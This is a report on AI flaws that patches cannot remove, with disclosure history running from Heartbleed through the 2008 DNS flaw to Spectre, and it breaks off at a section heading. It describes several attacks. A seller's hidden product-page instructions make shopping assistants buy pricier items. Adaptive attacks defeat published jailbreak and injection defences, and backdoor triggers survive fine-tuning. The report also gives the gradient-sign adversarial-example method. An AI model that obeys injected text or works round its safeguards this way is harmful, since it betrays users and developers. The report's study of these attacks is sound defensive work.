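# AI flaws that red teams find but developers cannot simply patch, and how such flaws are disclosed

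## What a patch is, and when an AI flaw cannot have one

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ or invite red teams to attack those systems and report weaknesses. A red team consists of people who attack with permission or in good faith, along with the automated systems that now do some of the same work. In ordinary software, the developer usually fixes a reported flaw with a patch, a limited change that removes the cause of the flaw and leaves the rest of the system working as before. A patch cannot remove some weaknesses in AI systems, because they follow from how developers design or train the system. Removing them takes a redesign, retraining or the loss of a function. This report calls these weaknesses structural flaws.

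Whether a flaw can be patched also matters for disclosure. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after an agreed or fixed time, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This practice is easiest to justify when a fix is on its way.

Most of these flaws are in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to text. Their developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. One common safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests. Another is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

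In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who prompts a model in a way that gets it to give help its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who places text in material the model reads, and the model obeys that text as if it came from the user. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who hides instructions on a product page so that automated shopping assistants buy a more expensive item. A developer who cannot patch against such attacks can still apply a mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without removing its cause.

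### An ordinary patch

Heartbleed, a bug that became public in 2014, had a very simple patch. The bug was in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. The library's heartbeat function lets a computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message and the message's length. The other computer then returns the same message. In the faulty versions, the replying computer copied as many bytes as the stated length without checking that the message it had received was that long. A message that overstated its length could bring back up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory. The blog post *Attack of the Week: OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) explained that this could include passwords and a server's private encryption keys.

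Henson (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, credited Neel Mehta of Google with finding the bug and two other programmers with preparing the repair. Its central addition is one comparison:

```
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

The left side adds up what a genuine message must contain: one byte for its type, two for the stated length, the content at its stated length, and 16 bytes of padding. The right side is the number of bytes that arrived. If the left side is larger, the stated length is false and the program drops the message. The patch added this comparison in both places where OpenSSL handled heartbeats, along with related checks on message size.

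A patch also needs evidence that it works. Mike Bland, a former Google programmer, wrote a test that sends 26 characters but states a length of 1,024. The software should send nothing back, but faulty versions return 1,024 characters, most of them from the computer's memory, according to the notes in Bland's *heartbeat_test.c* (2014). The program also sends messages with the correct length and checks that they come back complete. This tests the other half of the definition, that the rest of the system must work as before. *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (Bland, 2014) reports that version 1.0.1g, the first with the patch, passed every test.

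The repair was easy partly because the heartbeat standard already defined the correct behaviour, which was for the receiver to discard any message whose stated length was too large. The programmers only had to make the code comply. The cause was also easy to locate. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed Heap Buffer Over-Read in OpenSSL*, a classification by the US standards institute NIST, traces the leak through a chain of errors to a single missing operation.

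### Why a language model has no line to correct

A language model runs on ordinary code, but its answers are determined by billions of numbers, called weights, that no programmer wrote. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and further training makes it follow instructions and refuse some of them. Before the current generation of chatbots, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that vulnerabilities in such models are harder to pin down than those in ordinary software, because the models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic. CSET's *Securing AI* predicted that patches would close a hole only partly and would be expensive or reduce performance.

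When a red team finds a phrasing that gets past a model's refusal training, developers have no missing comparison to add. The weights that produced the harmful answer are also used to answer chemistry students, novelists and programmers, so a change that alters one answer can alter many others. Developers cannot tell from the weights which answers will change because, as Zingg and colleagues put it, no clear link connects the weights to what the model does. The intended behavior is also harder to specify than "discard a message that overstates its length", because reasonable people would disagree about whether many requests fall under "do not help anyone make a weapon".

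Zingg and colleagues review research on changing a model through unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge, and fine-tuning, a short additional round of training. They conclude that both methods are unreliable and sometimes only make the vulnerability harder to find. In their view, only retraining from scratch would give certainty that a particular vulnerability is gone, and developers are unlikely to pay for that after every discovery. Even a retrained model can produce something unsafe when its training data were safe, because it generates new text by design.

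Zingg and colleagues' argument concerns models whose weights, data and training methods are all public. Some of it does not apply to a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can change that model for every customer at once, whereas there is no established channel for sending updates to people who have downloaded a model. Zingg and colleagues also tie their conclusions to current tools and expect to revisit those conclusions.

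Some flaws in an AI product lie outside the model's weights. The software that loads the model, stores its conversations or connects it to other programs is ordinary code, and developers can patch its bugs.

### Five signs that a flaw is structural

Red teams and developers have to infer from a flaw's behaviour whether a simple repair exists. Five signs suggest that none does, but they don't prove it. Heartbleed would have shown at least one of them, and it was patched with a few lines of code.

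First, variants of the attack survive the repair. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured this directly. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight openly available models had given harmful help, 50 for each model, and tried four repair methods on four of the models. The methods leave the weights alone and alter the model's internal values while it runs, pushing it towards refusal. Around each failed request the researchers generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless requests that shared its structure or its alarming words. They also ran MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, were:

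| Repair method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless neighbours not refused (%) | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | −5.81 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.07 |

Every method helped a great deal but still left more than a tenth of the harmful requests without a refusal. The best score across all four models was 95.6%. These figures count refusals, so some of the remaining answers may have been useless to an attacker.

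Backdoors pose a related difficulty. These are hidden triggers that someone plants during training to switch off a model's safeguards. *Patcher* (2026) warns that fine-tuning tends to fix only the case a user reported, while the trigger keeps working in others. But if a variant of the attack still works, that may only mean the repair was incomplete. OpenSSL contained the heartbeat error in two places, so the attack would still have worked if a programmer had corrected only one.

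Second, the technique works on models from several vendors, which suggests that the cause is something the vendors share, such as how they train, rather than one company's mistake. Zingg and colleagues review research in which attacks developed with access to one model's weights sometimes succeed against unrelated models. But most individual failures transfer less well. Of the 309 distinct requests in PatchBench, 241 appear for only one model, though the real overlap is probably larger, because the count covers only exact wordings and the 50 failures the researchers kept for each model. A flaw that affects many organisations can also be patchable. Heartbleed affected a large part of the internet because so many organisations used the same library, and one patch to that library removed it.

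Third, an attacker who knows the defence defeats it again, in what researchers call an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites other work that broke all eight prompt-injection defences it examined, and adds that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing assistants is still limited in scope.

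That record is a reason to be cautious about reports of a clean repair. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small trained add-on that reduced the jailbreak rate to 0% across every behaviour tested. The test used three attack methods that other researchers had already published, so it does not show how well the add-on would resist an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

Defences have improved, however. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that success rates for prompt injection were falling over time, though they had not fallen far. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a rate of about 50% when an attacker has ten attempts. The failure of twelve defences also does not prove that every future defence will fail.

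Fourth, the cause is a property the system needs. An assistant that summarises email has to read text from strangers, and it is useful because it acts on what it reads. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that a model under this sort of attack is performing as designed and that the fault belongs to the application around it, which fails to control access or to detect malicious queries. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in placing responsibility on the application. Whoever is responsible, if the attack uses the same ability as the normal work, a developer cannot remove that ability without losing the normal work too. This sign doesn't establish whether the system needs the property in its present form, since people often call a feature indispensable until someone builds a product without it.

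Fifth, the repair damages ordinary use, as the table above shows. With the CAST method, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 29% of the harmless neighbouring requests, up from about 3%, while its exam score hardly changed. A developer who checked only the exam would have concluded that the repair did no harm. With AST, Gemma, a small Google model, refused more than 70% of those requests.

Yet how much damage a repair does depends heavily on the method. AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful requests on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, from 40.1% to 92.5%, and the model still answered 94.2% of the harmless ones. A single damaging repair is therefore better evidence of a poor method than of a flaw that cannot be patched. Damage from several independent methods is stronger evidence about the flaw. These methods were experimental and tested on small models, so the figures may not hold for the largest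 commercial systems.

### What developers can do instead

A developer who suspects a structural flaw still has several options, listed below roughly from least to most disruptive for users. The list does not rank them by how well they work, and the order can change from case to case. For example, a crude classifier may annoy more users than the removal of a function that few of them used. The International AI Safety Report describes how developers increasingly combine measures at several stages so that the failure of one does less harm.

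1. Block one input. The developer adds the reported request, or a pattern that matches it, to a filter. Hardly anyone else notices, but an attacker may only need to reword the request.

2. Update a classifier. The developer trains the screening model on examples of the new attack and leaves the main model alone. Users whose harmless requests resemble the attack bear the cost. The option also depends on control of the system, because anyone who runs a published model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

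3. Fine-tune the model. The additional training changes the weights themselves, so the developer has to test again for side effects well away from the original flaw.

4. Retrain the model. The developer starts again with different data or a different method. This is expensive, and customers receive what is in effect a new model. If the flaw came from the training method, using the same method again can bring it back.

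5. Redesign the surrounding system. The developer limits what the model can reach, or requires a person to approve purchases and outgoing messages. The model can still be fooled, but an attacker gains less from fooling it. Other companies that have built products on the old arrangement may have to change theirs.

6. Remove a function. An assistant might stop opening web pages, for example. Heartbleed offers a precedent: the security firm Synopsys notes that even the affected versions of OpenSSL were safe if someone had compiled them without the heartbeat function. Everyone who relied on the function loses it, whatever they used it for.

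7. Withdraw the model. This ends the attacks on the developer's own service, and all legitimate use along with them. It is not available for a model whose weights are already public, since, as Zingg and colleagues point out, the developer has no means of taking back the copies that other people hold.

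## Hardware and protocol flaws that no patch removed, 1988 to 2018

Structural flaws are older than language models. In 2008 vendors learned of a serious weakness in the internet's domain name system, and in 2017 of another in most modern processors. Both came from the design, so vendors could only reduce the danger. By then the industry had rules for handling reports of such flaws, which had grown out of a long argument about secrecy.

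### How coordinated disclosure arose

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded that year by paying Carnegie Mellon University to set up a team for such emergencies, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC became a go-between that passed reports of flaws to vendors and published warnings, and decades later it did the same for some AI systems.

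Many researchers came to distrust this arrangement because a vendor with no publication deadline could leave a flaw unfixed for years. Some turned to full disclosure, publishing every detail at once, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. Vendors objected that this helped attackers before customers had any protection.

CERT/CC (2000) took a middle position, announcing on Bugtraq that it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days helped attackers, who did not need that long, but conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

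In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC argues against making its default 45-day disclosure period either shorter or longer. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter period would not help much. But without a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC shortens the period when attackers are already using a flaw. It lengthens the period when the repair requires a change to a standard or to a core part of an operating system, so design flaws get more time.

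Others chose different periods, such as the 90 days set by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in any company's products. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they investigate and repair flaws internally.

### One report from receipt to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw in a router and gets no reply from the manufacturer can report it to CERT/CC through a web form. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, analysts then try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time.

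If CERT/CC accepts the report, it tries to reach the manufacturer. The 45 days run from the first attempt at contact, so the manufacturer cannot extend them by staying silent. While the manufacturer prepares and tests an update, CERT/CC can tell other vendors that use the same component, outside experts, and operators of critical infrastructure who seem to be at risk. The manufacturer or CERT/CC also assigns the flaw a CVE identifier, a shared catalogue number.

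On the agreed day, the manufacturer releases the update and CERT/CC publishes a note. CERT/CC credits the researcher in the note, unless the researcher prefers otherwise, and includes any statement from the manufacturer, even one disputing CERT/CC's assessment.

The disclosure procedure works well for one researcher and one vendor. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, called that case "largely a solved problem" in his testimony to the US Senate, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (Manion, 2018), but described disclosure among many vendors as still unsolved. A flaw in a shared design nearly always involves many vendors.

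### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A computer usually sends its query to a nearby server called a resolver, which finds the address and stores it in a cache for later users. To recognise a genuine reply, the resolver attaches a number, the transaction ID, to its own query and accepts only a reply with the same number. An attacker who guesses the number and replies before the real server can plant a false address in the cache, which is called cache poisoning. Anyone who uses that resolver may then reach the attacker's machine instead of, say, their bank's.

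The DNS standard allows 16 bits for the transaction ID, so there are 65,536 possible values. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) put the average number of guesses needed to find the ID at 32,768. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, found a way to make cache poisoning attacks far more effective than most experts had thought possible.

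Bellovin (2008), in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, pointed out that Paul Vixie had already described the basic idea behind the weakness in 1995, in a section titled "What We Cannot Fix".

Vendors met in secret at Microsoft's offices on 31 March 2008 to discuss a response. CERT/CC began notifying a wider group on 21 April, and on 8 July almost all DNS vendors released updates together. Many resolvers had sent every question from the same port, one of the numbered channels through which a computer sends and receives traffic. The updated versions picked a port at random for each question, so an attacker had to guess the port as well as the transaction ID. Each is a 16-bit number, so together they have up to 2^32 possible combinations.

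| | Random ID, known port | Random ID, random port |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 65,536 | about 4.3 billion |
| Average guesses needed | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion |
| Chance of success with 100 different forged replies | 1 in 655 | about 1 in 43 million |

The gain is slightly smaller in practice, because other programs use some ports and software may have to avoid the lowest 1,024. CERT/CC still judged that the change made attacks impractical. The change did not remove the cause, since a resolver still accepted any reply with the right numbers and could not check who had sent it. Some firewalls and routers also rewrite port numbers, which could undo the benefit. Funkwerk, an equipment maker, nevertheless told customers that its update had removed their susceptibility to the flaw.

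The vendors had hoped to keep the details of the attack secret for a month after releasing the updates, so that operators had time to install them. According to a timeline by DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators and researchers, the details stayed secret for 13 days. On 21 July a blogger guessed the method more or less correctly, and a security firm briefly published a confirmation. Working attack code followed two days later. On 30 July the magazine PCWorld reported that someone had poisoned an AT&T server.

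A full repair required a change to the protocol. ISC, which maintains the DNS program BIND, named DNSSEC as the only full solution in *CVE-2008-1447* (2008). With DNSSEC, a domain's owner signs its records cryptographically and the resolver checks the signature, so a lucky guess is no longer enough to get a forged record accepted.

Engineers had designed DNSSEC well before 2008, but it protects a name only if the domain's owner signs the records and the resolver checks them. Operators signed the top level in 2010. Signing remains optional below that level, and many owners have never done it, so the guessing defence still matters. *Cache poisoning vulnerabilities found in 2 DNS resolving apps* describes CVE-2025-40778, a later error in one program, BIND, that again let attackers plant forged records under some conditions. The article lists DNSSEC among several protections that would limit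 the damage.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Processors work much faster than main memory can supply data. Rather than wait, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but does not remove any data those instructions loaded into the cache, a small store of fast memory.

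A Spectre attack exploits these leftovers. The attacker gets the processor to run certain instructions in advance. These instructions read a secret, such as one letter of a password, and then load a memory location that depends on the letter. The processor discards the result, but the location stays in the cache. The attacker can then work out the letter by timing how quickly each possible location responds. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) reports an experiment that read the entire memory of a test program in this way. It also warns that JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a browser, can carry out such attacks.

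Meltdown uses a similar leak to read the memory of the kernel, the operating system's core. Vulnerable processors check slightly too late whether a program may read that memory. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) rated Meltdown easy to exploit and Spectre difficult. Meltdown was also easier to block, because operating systems could make most kernel memory inaccessible to the running program. That measure did not protect against Spectre, which needed changes to browsers, to the tools that build software, and to microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in its alert *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* that Spectre "is not easily patched".

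#### The embargo

Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, reported the flaws to the chip designers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August, but Google extended it to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to Digital Trends. The news leaked on 3 January, 216 days after Horn's report.

Intel (2018) told Congress that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users. It argued that telling more people would not have produced defences faster and would have made a leak more likely. The US government's emergency response team and CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel had reportedly told some customers earlier, including Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

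The experience of Linux developers counts against Intel's argument. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the Linux kernel, said in a talk covered by eWeek (2018) that he and some colleagues first heard rumours of the flaws in late October, almost five months after Horn's report. Intel then briefed the Linux companies SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical separately and did not let them talk to one another until the last week of December, so each developed its own solution. Intel left out Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux that many servers use. In the slides for a later talk, *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux*, Kroah-Hartman (2018) blames late notice for delaying the fixes.

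Developers of the BSD operating systems had about eleven days' warning of the flaws, and small cloud providers had none, according to a panel discussion that Edge (2018) reported in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*. Kees Cook of Google, a panelist, defended the embargo but criticized the choice of whom to notify. He said that if the news had leaked in July, users would have waited months for any fix. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, doubted that the secrecy had kept out the most capable attackers, since governments were probably watching the channels that insiders used.

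#### Replacing the processor

In its first published advice, CERT/CC wrote that "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware." A day later it withdrew the recommendation and told users to install updates. An Intel spokeswoman told VentureBeat (2018) about the change and described it as a correction of inaccuracies. VentureBeat suggested that there might be no unaffected processors to buy. CERT/CC said that its understanding was developing.

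The original statement about the cause held up better than the advice. Manion told the Senate six months later that fully resolving most of the flaws would require newly designed processors. In its revised note, CERT/CC calls replacing processors already in use "not practical", but urges buyers of new systems to take the flaws into account.

#### The cost of mitigation

The updates also caused new problems. Manion's testimony included examples of Intel microcode that made computers unstable, Windows updates that stopped some AMD machines from starting, and an early Meltdown update for Windows 7 that let any user read kernel memory and take over the computer. Vendors could fix those mistakes, but the loss of speed was harder to avoid because the mitigations make the processor and operating system spend time clearing away what speculation leaves behind. Individuals might not notice the slowdown,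 but Manion said operators of busy servers might have to buy more machines.

He therefore did not advise everyone to install the updates. Cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on the same hardware, faced the greatest risk. Individual users might gain little from the updates, and operators of industrial control systems needed to test them thoroughly first.

#### Later variants

By July 2018 researchers had published three more variants, and Manion expected new ones for "years and years". Kroah-Hartman also expected more, but hoped that automated tools would spare developers from "playing whack-a-mole for the next 10 years". Manion's forecast has proved accurate. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) cites Foreshadow from 2018, Retbleed and Branch History Injection from 2022, and Inception from 2023, among other works. Branch History Injection tested the protections that manufacturers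 had built into newer processors against one form of Spectre. *CCX* (2026), a paper on protected areas of memory in ARM processors, states that most modern hardware countermeasures to such attacks "have proven insufficient over time".

### What the two cases established

The DNS flaw and Spectre both showed most of the signs of a structural flaw. They affected many vendors at once and came from something the systems needed. The DNS flaw came from a protocol that every resolver had to share, and Spectre from the prediction that makes processors fast. Variants of Spectre also kept appearing, and the mitigations slowed ordinary work.

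In both cases the parties set a publication date without waiting for a complete fix. They had no alternative, because DNSSEC depended on millions of domain owners and new processors would take years to replace old ones. The embargo gave vendors time to prepare mitigations, and its length depended on how long that took. Once the mitigations were public, the remaining details were hard to keep secret. Outsiders grew suspicious even before Spectre and Meltdown were announced, because Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, was accepting changes that slowed Linux down.

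The cases also raised doubts about telling only those who can fix a flaw. When nobody can fix it completely, the people who run affected systems must do more of the work. One small cloud provider on Edge's panel had protected its customers by switching their sites to read-only mode, which it could have planned in advance. Manion recommended notifying more organisations but keeping the embargo shorter, because each additional party makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC had an interest in this argument because it had been left out itself, but Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Intel also changed its practice. Kroah-Hartman said that it gave Linux developers proper notice of Foreshadow in August 2018.

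Knowing about a weakness had not been enough to prompt a redesign. Manion noted that researchers had discussed the issues behind Spectre and Meltdown in 1995, the same year Vixie warned about DNS. Cook said developers often ignored timing leaks because nobody had a practical attack, and he thought they should mitigate such problems earlier when the drawbacks were acceptable.

### Deadlines and embargoes in 2026

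People who embargo a flaw assume that few others will find it before the embargo ends. AI tools have made that less safe to assume for ordinary software bugs. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded*, the research organisation Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious or critical vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. Anthropic's Glasswing programme has reportedly found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws, some still unpublished.

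Maintainers of free software disagree about how to handle flaws found with language models. In April 2026 the developer Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any such flaw, and to stop handling these reports under embargo. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS programs seemed to agree. One of the three was BIND, whose maintainers had taken part in the secret work of 2008.

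ROI AI (2026), a company that promotes AI for security work, took the opposite view in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, arguing that public reports pressure maintainers and show attackers where to look. It had sent about a dozen reports to one project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant, answered that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without replying, so the silence proved little. He added that secrecy slows repairs, and that an attacker with the same tool might find the flaw in the meantime.

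Formal disclosure deadlines have changed less than the volume of reports. CERT/CC still allows 45 days. The security company VulnCheck allows 120 days with no extensions, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Under VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the timetable may lapse, and the embargo with it, if a vendor says it does not intend to fix a flaw or issue an advisory.

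## Adversarial examples and the first notice about a learning method, 2013 to 2024

The flaws in DNS and in processors came from designs that engineers had chosen and written down. In 2013 researchers reported a flaw in neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple arithmetic and whose behaviour depends mostly on weights learned in training. By then these networks were among the best systems for recognising objects in photographs.

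In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network recognised correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. The changes they found were almost invisible. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every picture in one altered set an ostrich. The researchers called these altered inputs adversarial examples, and they found one for every picture they tried on every network they studied.

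Random noise has a much weaker effect than adversarial changes. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still recognised about half. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others that had a different number of layers or were trained on different pictures. The share that did so ranged from 2% to 87% between pairs of digit-recognition networks. Even so, the shared failures suggested that the weakness came from something the networks had in common.

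### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that starts with a much simpler system, a linear model. A linear model multiplies each input, such as the brightness of one pixel, by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which determines the label.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by no more than a small amount, ε. The most effective choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score in the same direction. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by:

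```
shift = ε × m × n
```

With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. Each input changes by at most 0.01, but together the changes are enough to change the label of any picture whose score was less than 1 from the dividing line.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1, random changes typically move the score by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03. With 100,000 inputs and the same weights, the attacker's shift would grow to 100 and the random shift only to about 0.3.

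A deep network is not linear, so the attacker cannot simply read off the signs of the weights. Instead, the attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the network's error changes as each input increases. Goodfellow and colleagues' method changes every input by ε in the direction that increases the error:

```
x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)
```

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, L measures the network's error, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each component of the gradient. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, though the digits were still readable, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

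The method works on deep networks because designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore saw a tension between making networks easy to train and making them resist attack, but they did not think it was permanent. A large enough network can in principle represent a function that ignores tiny changes, but ordinary training does not favour such a function.

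### Adversarial training and its cost

The obvious remedy was adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against the network as it learns and train it to label the attacked inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the digits it still got wrong was 81.4%.

Making a network resist adversarial examples can reduce its ordinary accuracy, depending on the task. On handwritten digits, the error rate on unaltered pictures fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But Goodfellow and colleagues noted that no network had yet resisted adversarial examples while matching the best accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) still described a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance in many fields, and chose the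 board game Go partly because it has no such trade-off.

Adversarial training has other limits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noted that it was difficult to do with large collections of photographs, and that training against one kind of alteration protected only partly against others. One of the best adversarially trained networks they tested labelled 47% of small photographs correctly under attack. An undefended network got almost none right, so the training helped a great deal but did not remove the flaw.

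### Defences that failed once the attacker knew them

Other researchers looked for defences that worked differently, and many reported success. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that researchers had claimed would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. All nine came from papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference in the field.

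Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Some rounded or compressed the picture first, some added randomness, and others passed the picture through a very long chain of calculations. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual search no longer found them. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient by substituting a smooth approximation for the obstructing step or by averaging over the randomness. They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

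One of these defences recoded each pixel's brightness and combined this with adversarial training. Its designers had reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

The two defences that performed as originally claimed were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues left out two others that came with mathematical proofs, so their results do not show that every approach fails.

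The study helped make adaptive attacks the standard test. Athalye and colleagues specified that testers must construct the attack after the defence is complete, because a real attacker is not limited to older attacks. Combined defences also need this test. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already reported that combinations of weak defences could be defeated, with little visible distortion, by attacks designed for those combinations.

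*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, most of which had already withstood adaptive attacks in earlier tests.

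Designers had often called their tests adaptive but reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing could not be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail. They also allowed that some of the ideas might still be useful. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later took the same approach to testing language-model defences.

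### Changing the architecture: the experiments with Go

If training and added defences do not fix a flaw, a developer might replace the network's architecture, the way its layers connect. Tseng and colleagues tried this and two other defences on KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human.

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported an attacking program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. It won mainly by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones vulnerable to capture, a danger KataGo failed to detect. Human experts could copy the method, and it also worked against several other strong programs.

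Go seemed a good place to look for a complete repair. The rules limit what an attacker can do, and people can easily learn to avoid the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to the program's training.
2. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against an attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.
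3. They built a new Go program on a vision transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging a group's safety that failed on large groups.

The results depend on how much the defending program searches before each move, measured in visits. KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits, while the vision transformer needs about 32,768 to play as well as top humans.

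| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Games won by attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, 2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97 |
| Added positions (December 2023) | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91 |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker from the series | 65,536 | 42 |
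| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

Each defence stopped or weakened the attacks it was trained on. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers. But attackers kept finding new versions of the ring, often with small differences that would not have troubled a human player. The separately trained attacker in the table took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat, but it almost always lost when that program searched further.

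The vision transformer result is evidence that a new architecture alone may not remove a flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the remaining cause was self-play, the method of training a program against copies of itself, because such a program rarely meets an unfamiliar strategy. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so they thought training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. KataGo's weakness is a mistake in strategy rather than a response to invisible changes in its input, so the result is only indirect evidence about image recognition.

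### A notice with no vendor to notify

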